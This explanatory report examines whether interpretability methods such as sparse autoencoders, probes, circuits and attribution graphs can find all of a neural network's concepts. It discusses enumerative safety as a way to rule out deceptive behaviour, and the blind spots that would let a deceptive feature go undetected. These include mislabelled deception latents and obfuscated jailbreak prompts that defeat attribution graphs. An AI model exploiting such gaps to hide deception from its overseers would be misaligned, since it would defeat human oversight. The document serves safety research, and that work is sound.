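# Can Interpretability Research Assume It Has Found All of a Neural Network's Internal Concepts?

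## What researchers look for inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Developers design a training process that adjusts the network's parameters until the outputs are good enough, but they don't write the network's computations by hand. Researchers therefore have to search for the distinctions a network makes, such as whether it treats true statements differently from false ones. They have produced long lists of these distinctions, but it is an open question whether any such list can be treated as complete. The question matters most when a search finds nothing, because failing to find a concept shows that the network lacks it only if the search would have found it if it were there.

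### Layers, activations and neurons

A neural network is a stack of layers. A language model first turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers. Each layer computes new lists from the ones it receives, and the model turns the last layer's numbers into a prediction of the next token. An activation is the list of numbers one layer computes for one piece of input. If the list has 4,000 entries, the activation is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and researchers talk about directions in that space.

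*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes a shared channel called the residual stream in transformers, the design behind most current language models. The residual stream holds one running list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to it. Many parts of the network therefore put information into the same space.

Each neuron in a network computes a single number. The obvious way to find out what the network represents is to see which inputs make each neuron's number large. This sometimes works well. For example, some neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 respond to curves and little else. But another neuron in the same network responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call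 such neurons polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons in large language models rarely seem to match one clean property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from some twenty institutions, notes that attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, are also polysemantic.

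### Features, concepts and the internal ontology

Researchers look for units that the network's wiring diagram does not show. A feature is a pattern in the activations that they treat as one unit of what the model represents. A concept is the distinction that a feature stands for, such as "text in Arabic". The internal ontology is the whole set of distinctions that a model represents and uses. If a researcher can recover a distinction from the activations but it has no influence on what the model does, it is not part of the model's ontology.

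Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish features from concepts in nearly the same way. They define a feature as a number and a concept as a quality that an input may or may not have, which they specify with a description in ordinary language. This definition is convenient for experiments, but it excludes distinctions that a network makes and people have no words for, so this report uses "concept" more broadly.

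Usage in the field is loose, and "feature" is the worst offender. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and are not fully happy with any of them:

- A feature could be any function of the input. This lets in too much, since an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would count.
- A feature could be any property that humans understand. This lets in too little. If AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein structures, relied on some chemical pattern that chemists had not noticed, one would still want to call it a feature.
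- A feature could be a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They prefer this one and admit that it is slightly circular.

Some writers use "feature" to mean a property of the input. Others use it to mean a direction in activation space, or a unit of computation, meaning a variable that later layers use. These definitions don't always pick out the same things. For example, a direction may track a property of the input even though no later layer uses it. A count of features is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which definition was used.

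### More features than dimensions

Most methods for finding features rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space that add together. Sharkey and colleagues break it into two claims: when several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, and the intensity of a concept corresponds to the length of its contribution. In symbols, if feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and strength $x_i$, then

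$$a = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots$$

The standard illustration of the hypothesis comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words. Taking the list for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty. The hypothesis allows a feature to depend on the input in a complicated way, but requires the step from features to activations to be simple. One reason to expect this arrangement is that layers mostly multiply and add, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step. There is good evidence that some concepts are represented this way, but the much stronger claim that all of them are is disputed.

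In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If the directions all had to be at right angles to one another, a space of $n$ dimensions would have room for only $n$ features.

Take three features and two dimensions, and place the directions like the spokes of a three-pointed star, 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

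To read a feature back, multiply the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and add up the results. As Zhao writes it out, the answer is the true strength plus interference from every other feature that happens to be present:

$$w_i \cdot a = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j$$

In the star, each pair of directions has a product of −0.5, so each feature present lowers the readings of the other two by half its own strength. Networks commonly include a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and here it removes much of this error.

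| True strengths | Activation | Raw readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, recovery is perfect. With two at full strength, the readings show the right pair, but at half their strength. A weak feature next to a strong one disappears, and when all three are present they cancel out. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only about 0.7% of inputs. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely present.

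Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained very small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more features per dimension, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

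These were toy networks on artificial data, and the paper says it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* breaks a layer of 512 neurons in a small but real language model into more than 4,000 features, which is consistent with the toy results. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which reruns the toy model with all features equally important, describes a regime in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still fails to store some that are in the data. Even a complete list of a network's features may therefore omit many of the features in its data.

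### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, older tools for finding structure in data will miss many of them. Principal component analysis returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so it cannot return all three spokes of the star. Researchers usually replace these tools with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary.

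A researcher first runs the model on a large body of text and records the activations $a$ at one layer. The encoder, the first half of the SAE, multiplies each activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each entry, and sets negative results to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\, a + b_e)$$

The result $z$ is the sparse code. It is usually much longer than the activation it came from, but on any one input nearly all of its entries are zero. The decoder then turns the code back into an approximate activation:

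$$\hat{a} = W_d\, z + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up the directions whose entries are active, each multiplied by its strength. This is the sum from the linear representation hypothesis again, now with directions that the SAE has learned. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over the recorded activations:

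$$\text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with every active entry, and the number $\lambda$ weights the penalty relative to the error. Some SAEs instead enforce sparsity by keeping only the $K$ largest entries of the code. Zhao points out that without sparsity, one could rotate the whole dictionary and rebuild the activations equally well, so there would be no reason to expect any single entry to mean anything.

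Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Many papers call it a feature, but Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers increasingly prefer "latent". Having a separate word is useful because a latent may or may not match a feature that the model uses. The SAE does not name its latents, so a person or a language model looks at the texts on which a latent is most active and proposes a description, such as "citations in scientific papers". Researchers can then test the description by using it to label new texts and checking whether the labels agree with the latent's values.

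The common score for how well an SAE rebuilds activations is variance explained:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert a - \bar{a} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activation and both sums run over a set of test inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 0. The score weights features by how much they contribute to the variance in the activations. Suppose a layer holds two features, at right angles and equally strong when present. One is present on half of all inputs and the other on one input in a thousand. An SAE that captured the common feature and missed the rare one would score about 0.996.

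### Probes, ablation and steering

SAEs propose features. Researchers have other tools for finding a particular concept, or for checking whether a proposed feature does anything.

A probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations. To build one for "this sentence is false", a researcher collects sentences labelled true or false, records the activations they produce, and trains a simple model to predict the label. If the probe is linear, the result is a direction in activation space. Researchers must name the concept in advance and have enough labelled data to define it, so, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, a probe can find only what someone was already looking for. It also shows only a correlation, because a probe can succeed using information that is in the activations but that the network never uses.

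Ablation means removing a component, usually by setting its value to zero, to see what changes. It is a special case of patching, in which researchers replace a value with one recorded on another input. For example, they can insert activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy at different places in a run on the capital of France, and see which insertions switch the answer from Paris to Rome. Steering means adding a direction to the activation, $a + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, to see whether the output shifts. Roughly, ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce it. Zhao warns that both can push a network into states it would never reach on its own, so a single striking result is weak evidence.

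Neither ablation nor steering strictly needs a named concept. Researchers can ablate every latent in turn, or steer along a direction nobody has described, and observe the effect. But someone has to choose which behaviour to measure during ablation, and in practice steering usually starts from a named concept, since the aim is typically something like making a model less sycophantic. Peng and colleagues base their case for SAEs on whether a task takes the concept as an input or produces it as an output. Detection and steering tasks take it as an input, and SAEs did worse on them than simpler methods in large evaluations. Peng and colleagues think SAEs have the advantage in discovery, where the concept is the output. The distinction seems methodologically right to me, but finding unknown concepts is a much weaker achievement than finding all of them.

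### Three assumptions about a model's ontology

Suppose a researcher has a dictionary of latents with descriptions, searches it for anything related to deceiving users, and finds nothing. The conclusion they draw depends on whether they assume the dictionary includes all of the network's concepts.

One assumption is that researchers have a complete list of the distinctions a model uses, known as its ontology. If so, failing to find a distinction on the list would show that the model doesn't use it. This has to be assumed because, according to Zhao, no theorem yet shows that the features researchers recover are a model's unique and complete internal ontology.

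Another possibility is that researchers know only some of the network's concepts. The concepts on their list may be sound, and finding a deception feature would still be informative. Not finding one would be evidence that the network lacks one only to the extent that the method tends to detect features of that kind.

A network's ontology may also be an unreliable picture of the world, whether or not researchers have listed all its concepts. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Researchers who tested such a feature only on anglers' photographs could label it "fish", but it would fail on a fish in a river.

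A network's concepts can be unreliable whether or not researchers have listed them all, because a list is complete if it covers every concept in the model, however well those concepts match the world. Someone could list every feature the fish classifier uses, including fingers, and have a complete and accurate account of a network that is wrong about fish. The list could also have gaps while the concepts are poor, and filling those gaps would not make the classifier any more accurate.

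## Five things "complete" can mean

A list of a network's features can be complete in at least five senses, and it can be complete in one but badly incomplete in another.

| Sense | What it requires | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every concept the network uses is on the list | No general measure; a count, where someone knows the full set |
| Reconstruction | The entries on the list add up to the network's activations | Variance explained |
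| Causal sufficiency | A model run from the list behaves like the original | Loss recovered, and several scores named "completeness" |
| Interpretation | People understand every entry correctly | How well the descriptions predict when each entry is active |
| Scope | All this holds for inputs that nobody has examined | Tests on new kinds of input |

### Coverage

Coverage is the sense that matters most when a search finds nothing. It is the number of the model's concepts on the list divided by the number the model uses. For a real language model, nobody knows the second number. One way round this is to check a family of concepts that the model evidently has. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, recall an example from work on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The model could name every London borough, but researchers found features for only about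 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million latents. That figure doesn't measure the dictionary's coverage in general, because boroughs are a small and unusual sample of what the model knows. The model might also represent some boroughs as combinations of other features, in which case the dictionary isn't missing them.

Researchers can also create the concepts themselves. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) made images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, of which only five determined the correct labels. They trained a network on the images, used several methods to extract five concepts from it, and asked people which shape each concept picked out. Their own method recovered all five, principal component analysis recovered 3.9 on average, and an earlier concept-finding method called ACE recovered three. They could measure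 coverage cleanly only because they had decided in advance which concepts there were to find.

### Reconstruction

A dictionary can contain every concept and still rebuild the activations poorly. O'Neill and colleagues describe a bias called shrinkage, in which SAEs that penalise the strengths of their active entries tend to return strengths that are too small. Suppose an SAE has every direction right but returns each strength at half its true value. The error is then half of each activation, so its variance is a quarter of the original and variance explained is only 0.75.

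Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case of the opposite failure, in which the score is almost perfect but the dictionary misses a great deal. The cause is massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. They often depend very little on the input, and they cause attention heads to focus on the tokens where they occur. They are so large that most of the variance at a layer can lie along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

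Call PC1's share of the variance $w_1$, and let FVU stand for the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus variance explained. The total then splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

"Content" here means everything outside PC1. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost exactly, so the PC1 term nearly vanishes and the reported error is roughly the content error multiplied by $1 - w_1$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, $1 - w_1$ is about 1/890. The SAE left 33% of the content variance unexplained, which gives:

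$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} \approx \frac{0.33}{890} \approx 0.00037$$

Variance explained is therefore 99.96%. By the same calculation, an SAE that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and nothing else would have scored about 99.89%. What the real dictionary captured about the rest of the activation added 0.07 percentage points.

Their correction, called bypass, removes the PC1 component from each activation, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the component back before the language model uses the reconstruction. The model still gets the signal it needs for attention, while the SAE can use its active entries for other things. Content error fell in every model they tested, by between 0.8% and 33.9%, and the damage from running the language model on the reconstruction fell by up to 44%. Content error fell most in Qwen-2.5-7B, but that would still leave about 22% of the content variance unexplained,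 down from 33%.

Bypass had a larger effect on which latents looked important. Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's predictions worsen when they set each one to zero. Delisle and Tan took the top 50 and checked whether a second SAE, trained from a different random start, contained a close match for each. In the affected models, 4% to 39.5% had a match, and bypass raised this to between 73% and 99.5%.

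Their explanation is that an SAE can rebuild PC1 from one latent that points along it, or from many latents that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. The latents that do this vary from run to run. Setting one of them to zero breaks the cancellation and causes a lot of damage, so the latent looks important even though it may not correspond to any feature of the model. Results from four models support this explanation: removing only the part of each top latent that lay outside PC1 reproduced at least 88% of the damage. SAEs that penalise the strengths of active entries largely avoided the instability, while those that limit only the number of active entries were prone to it.

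How much this affects published scores depends on the dictionary. In the released Qwen Scope dictionaries, content error was typically about 99 times the total error, but the two were nearly equal once the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme values were removed. The gap was 5% or less for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, which OpenAI trained on normalised activations. A high score for variance explained can therefore be reliable or nearly meaningless, and readers can't tell which without knowing how the researchers treated the largest activations. Content error is also still weighted by variance, so faint or rare features have little effect on it.

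### Causal sufficiency

Variance explained treats all errors of the same size alike, but some of them matter much more to the network than others. Researchers can check this by replacing the real activations with the rebuilt ones and letting the network carry on from there. Loss recovered, as O'Neill and colleagues define it, compares the network's prediction error in three conditions:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\text{SAE}} - CE_{\text{original}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{original}}}$$

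Here $CE$ is cross-entropy, the average penalty for the model's next-token predictions, where lower is better. The subscripts show whether the model runs on the rebuilt activations, the real ones, or activations set to zero. Perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The zero condition makes a high score rather easy to get. If the original loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 10, an SAE that raises the loss to 2.4, a 20% increase, still recovers 95%. Setting activations to zero also deletes the massive activations that the model relies on, which probably makes a high score even easier to get. Delisle and Tan avoid this problem by reporting the plain increase in loss.

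Yeh and colleagues developed a completeness score for sets of concepts in classifiers. They measure how strongly each concept is present in an input, train a small network to turn those strengths back into activations, and run the rest of the classifier on the result:

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

$A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy achievable this way, $A_{\text{model}}$ is the classifier's own accuracy, and $A_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy of guessing. For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, four concepts scored 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%.

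Two of the four concepts track negative language and two track positive language. A set like this can be enough for the classifier's final decision while leaving out most of the distinctions the network made in reaching it, so it would be odd to conclude that the classifier has only four concepts.

A list can also be nearly complete in coverage and reconstruction but have a completeness score of 0. Yeh and colleagues consider a model with $m$ independent yes-or-no inputs, each equally likely to be on or off, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on. If $m$ is 100 and a researcher has found 99 of the inputs, coverage and variance explained are both 99%. But the missing input is as likely to be on as off, so the 99 known inputs give no information about whether the total is odd, and the completeness score is 0. Real networks are unlikely to be this fragile in general, but the example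 shows that a small gap in the list doesn't always mean a small gap in the explanation.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that, for one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, the main term of the score is how often one could guess the prediction correctly from the concept alone. If the model predicts "yes" on 90% of inputs with the concept and 10% of inputs without it, the term is 0.9. A concept the model doesn't use would score just as well if it accompanied the real cause of the prediction. The score therefore measures whether concepts are enough to predict the model's behaviour, which is weaker than showing that they produce it.

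### Circuits that pass one test and fail another

Researchers get closer to causes by intervening on the network. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They looked for a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components that carries out the task, and arrived at one with 26 attention heads.

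To test it, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences about unrelated names. They then measured $F$, the average gap between the model's score for the right name and its score for the wrong one. The whole model $M$ had $F(M) = 3.56$, and the circuit $C$ fell short of that by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the full performance. They call this match between the circuit and the whole model faithfulness.

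They also noticed that an account of a model can easily be faithful with parts missing. When they disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, performance dropped by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. Suppose a model has two identical circuits in parallel and gives the right answer if either one works. A researcher who finds one has a perfectly faithful account that covers half of the mechanism.

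Their completeness test is designed to catch this. It removes the same set of components $K$ from the circuit and from the whole model and asks whether the two still behave alike. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the following difference should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If the researcher removes the one parallel circuit they know about, their account has nothing left in it but the model works as before, so the difference between the two is large.

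A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to check them all. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets, or whole groups of heads with the same function, the differences between the circuit and the whole model were small, so the circuit looked complete. But when they searched for damaging subsets by adding one component at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original performance. A cruder circuit without the backup heads had performed within 0.1 of the whole model, closer than the final circuit, yet random removals were enough to show that it was incomplete. Whether a circuit looks complete therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers test it.

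*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) approaches the same problem by sorting connections into logic gates. If a component needs both of its inputs (an AND gate), corrupting either one in a normal run changes the output, so a search that corrupts one input at a time finds both. If either input is enough (an OR gate), corrupting one changes nothing, and the search can miss it. Restoring one input in a corrupted run instead reveals the inputs to an OR gate and misses those to an AND gate. The paper combines the two interventions and also separates out "ADDER" gates, whose inputs each contribute to a total. This seems like a clear improvement on using either intervention alone, though it still presupposes a particular task and choice of components.

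The result also depends on what value replaces the parts left out of the circuit. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the example of a part whose output is constant but not zero. If researchers leave this part out and set its output to zero, the circuit may appear to fail badly. If they replace its output with the value from another input, nothing changes and the circuit looks fine.

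### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build circuits from learned features instead of attention heads. Each transformer layer contains a block called an MLP, which processes each token position separately. They train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. In their preferred version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs' outputs with these predictions gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was very confident, so the figure understates agreement on ordinary text.

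A replacement whose output differs from the original model's half the time is an unreliable basis for explaining any one answer. So for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs and add it back as a fixed quantity. This correction guarantees that the outputs match exactly, even with a useless dictionary, which would only need a larger correction.

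They draw the result as an attribution graph, in which arrows run from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the output. The corrections appear as error nodes. An error node influences other nodes but has no arrows leading into it and no description, so a researcher tracing the computation backwards has to stop there.

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives plain definitions of both:

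- The completeness score is the share of each node's inputs that comes from features or tokens and not from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.
- The replacement score is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that run through features the whole way.

On an example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

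The completeness scores are close but the replacement scores are far apart, and this seems to be mostly because errors compound along a path. For a different prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer version and 3.7 for the per-layer one. If 80% of the influence survives each step in the cross-layer version, about 60% survives the whole path. If 78% survives each step in the per-layer version, about 40% does. This rough calculation comes close to the reported replacement scores. It also suggests that a completeness score of 0.80 is less reassuring than it sounds for a computation with many steps.

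Neither score counts what the graph leaves out by design. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, so their graphs don't explain why the model moved information from one place to another. In their example, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as correct, but leaves out how the model worked out that 1945 was the right year.

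*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards for explanations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. The second standard is much stricter, but Ameisen and colleagues argue that even meeting it isn't enough, because a transcoder with zero error on its training data could still have learned a different function that happens to agree on that data.

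Their own check is to disturb a feature and compare the effects in the original model and in its error-corrected replacement. One layer later, the two effects had fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

### Interpretation

None of the scores above depend on what people think the features mean. Shuffling all the descriptions in a dictionary would not change its variance explained or loss recovered. Correct descriptions also don't show that a dictionary is complete, since a researcher could correctly describe every borough feature in a dictionary that has no feature for 40% of the boroughs.

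O'Neill and colleagues test a latent's description by asking a language model to use it to predict which texts activate the latent. A good description picks out most of the texts that activate the latent (high recall) and few others (high precision).

A sensible description of a feature can be wrong, as an example from arithmetic shows. Ameisen and colleagues compared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, with every addition problem in a fixed range, so they knew exactly when each feature was active. They found many mistakes in the descriptions they had written from ordinary text. For example, they had described a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums that end in 5. That description has perfect recall, because adding such numbers always gives a sum that ends in 5. But ten ordered pairs of final digits give such a sum, and only two of them consist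 of 6 and 9, so the description's precision would be about 20% on evenly mixed problems. Nobody would notice the error if the test texts happened to contain mostly numbers ending in 6 and 9.

They expect worse errors for features related to refusing requests, where no one can list all the cases. Such errors could make a search fail even when the dictionary covers the concept. For example, a latent for deceiving users might be described as "dialogue in fiction", so a search for deception would miss it.

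Yeh and colleagues point out that a set of concepts can also have a high completeness score but make no sense to people. They take this as a sign that the network may rely on concepts that are hard to explain. Some newer methods try to rebuild activations from descriptions in ordinary language, which would make it harder for a bad description to get a good reconstruction score.

### Scope

Researchers calculate each of these measures on a particular set of inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this explicit by defining an explanation as faithful to a model over a stated distribution of data. Claims that a list is complete usually omit the distribution.

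Wang and colleagues studied sentences from 15 templates in which only one of the two names appears twice. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Some heads in the circuit attended to this new repetition, and the analysis, limited to the original sentences, could not explain how the model handled it.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example closer to safety work. They disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. This did not surprise them, because the prompt is unlike typical text and the transcoder is likely to handle it poorly. But people trying to get around a model's safeguards will often write such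 prompts, so a dictionary may be least complete on the inputs that safety researchers care about most.

One response is to claim completeness only within one domain. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones across a range of sparsity levels. The researchers conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features required for one domain. Narrowing the scope is sensible and probably does improve coverage within medicine. However, their evidence for "all" is mainly that the reconstruction error is small and has little simple structure left, and an SAE can have a small error and still miss features.

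### Whether the concepts are accurate

None of the five senses requires the network's concepts to be accurate, as the fish classifier that relied on fingers showed. Yeh and colleagues found a similar case in an animal photo classifier, where grass texture was important for identifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Leaving grass off the list because it has nothing to do with being a rabbit would make the list describe the network less accurately.

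## The argument that a large enough list of features describes the whole model

Some interpretability researchers have hoped that a complete list of a model's features would let them say what the model will never do. The argument has three premises:

1. Everything the model represents is a direction in activation space.
2. Each direction has one meaning, which people can understand.
3. A search can find all the directions.

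If these assumptions are true, a long enough list of features describes the whole model, and someone who checked every item could rule out behaviours that no test had provoked. Researchers call this plan enumerative safety, or safety by enumeration.

In 2024, Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, criticised the "strong feature hypothesis", Smith's name for the assumption behind the plan to list every feature and check each one. Smith wasn't sure how many researchers would defend the hypothesis if someone spelled it out, but the plan makes little sense without it.

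### What Anthropic's researchers claimed and what they hoped

The safety argument goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper on very small networks. Elhage and colleagues wanted good reason to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and said it was unclear how anyone could show this. A list of every feature seemed promising because researchers could use it to make claims about all the basic units of a network's computation, and so begin to show that certain kinds of circuit do not exist.

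Researchers also hoped to catch dangers that nobody had thought to look for, which a probe cannot do. Someone reading through a complete list of features would come across a worrying one even if they hadn't expected it.

Elhage and colleagues suggested aiming to show that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, rather than that the model has no such feature. A model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too, since it could hardly summarise a spy novel without some concept of deceit. The claim about circuits is much harder to establish, because it requires an account of how the features are connected as well as a list of them. The dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet contains about 580 trillion pairs, so nobody could check even the pairs one at a time.

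In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explains why the list would have to be complete. Machine learning researchers usually measure average performance over some distribution of inputs, but "a model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike any researchers have tried. Nobody can try every input, but a complete set of features might give researchers a finite list to go through instead. Olah hoped that features would form families, such as one feature for each token in each language, so that people could understand the pattern without reading millions of entries.

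Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working. It depended on solving both superposition and the problem of scaling the analysis to large models. He limited it to "deliberate" failures, and said it was very unclear how to define those.

Anthropic's researchers made more modest claims about their results. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy models and hypothesised that linear representations are widespread, partly from an intuition that other kinds are inefficient. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of the 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, reports many features that seem relevant to safety but says it does not show that any of them are useful for safety in practice. So the critique of enumeration challenges a hope that guided a research programme but doesn't refute any of the programme's reported results.

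### The weak and strong linear hypotheses

Smith separated two claims that researchers often treated as one. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents some of its features as directions, and the strong one is that it represents all of them this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) adopt this distinction in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They list linear representations of film review sentiment, the latitude of places, refusal and many other things, so the weak hypothesis is well supported.

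Finding many linear features is poor evidence that all of a model's features are linear, because researchers mostly search with linear probes, steering vectors and SAEs, which are good at finding directions. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. A substantial share of the papers they classified assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools. The mathematical results that Lee and colleagues discuss in most detail apply only to a model's last layer, so they can't support claims about the middle layers.

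Apparent counterexamples also need care, because whether a representation is linear depends on the choice of feature. Lee and colleagues recall a study of a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms that the researchers did not try at first. They first used linear probes to tell black pieces from white ones, and the probes were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which looks like evidence of a non-linear representation. Accuracy rose to 99% when they used probes to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

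### Days of the week as a circle

The best-known challenge to the strong hypothesis is *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether some features need two or more dimensions and cannot be split into simpler ones.

A two-dimensional feature always has two coordinates, so the difficulty is to say when it is really one feature and not two. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its parts $a$ and $b$ meet either of two conditions:

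- The parts are independent, so that $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of places might be like this.
- The parts never occur together. Breeds of dog might be like this, if the model gives each breed its own direction.

A circle meets neither condition. If the model places day number $k$ at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

then knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to at most two values, and both coordinates are usually active at once.

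To find such features, they grouped SAE latents that pointed in similar directions and looked at the shape each group formed. In GPT-2, they found days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open-weight model.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then changed the day represented in the circular plane and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer did, which is strong evidence that the plane carries the information about the day. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday problems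 right, so a model can have this kind of structure without being able to use it for calendar arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multidimensional features. They don't know whether this is because few exist, because most have more than two dimensions, or because their method misses them.

### Olah's revised definition

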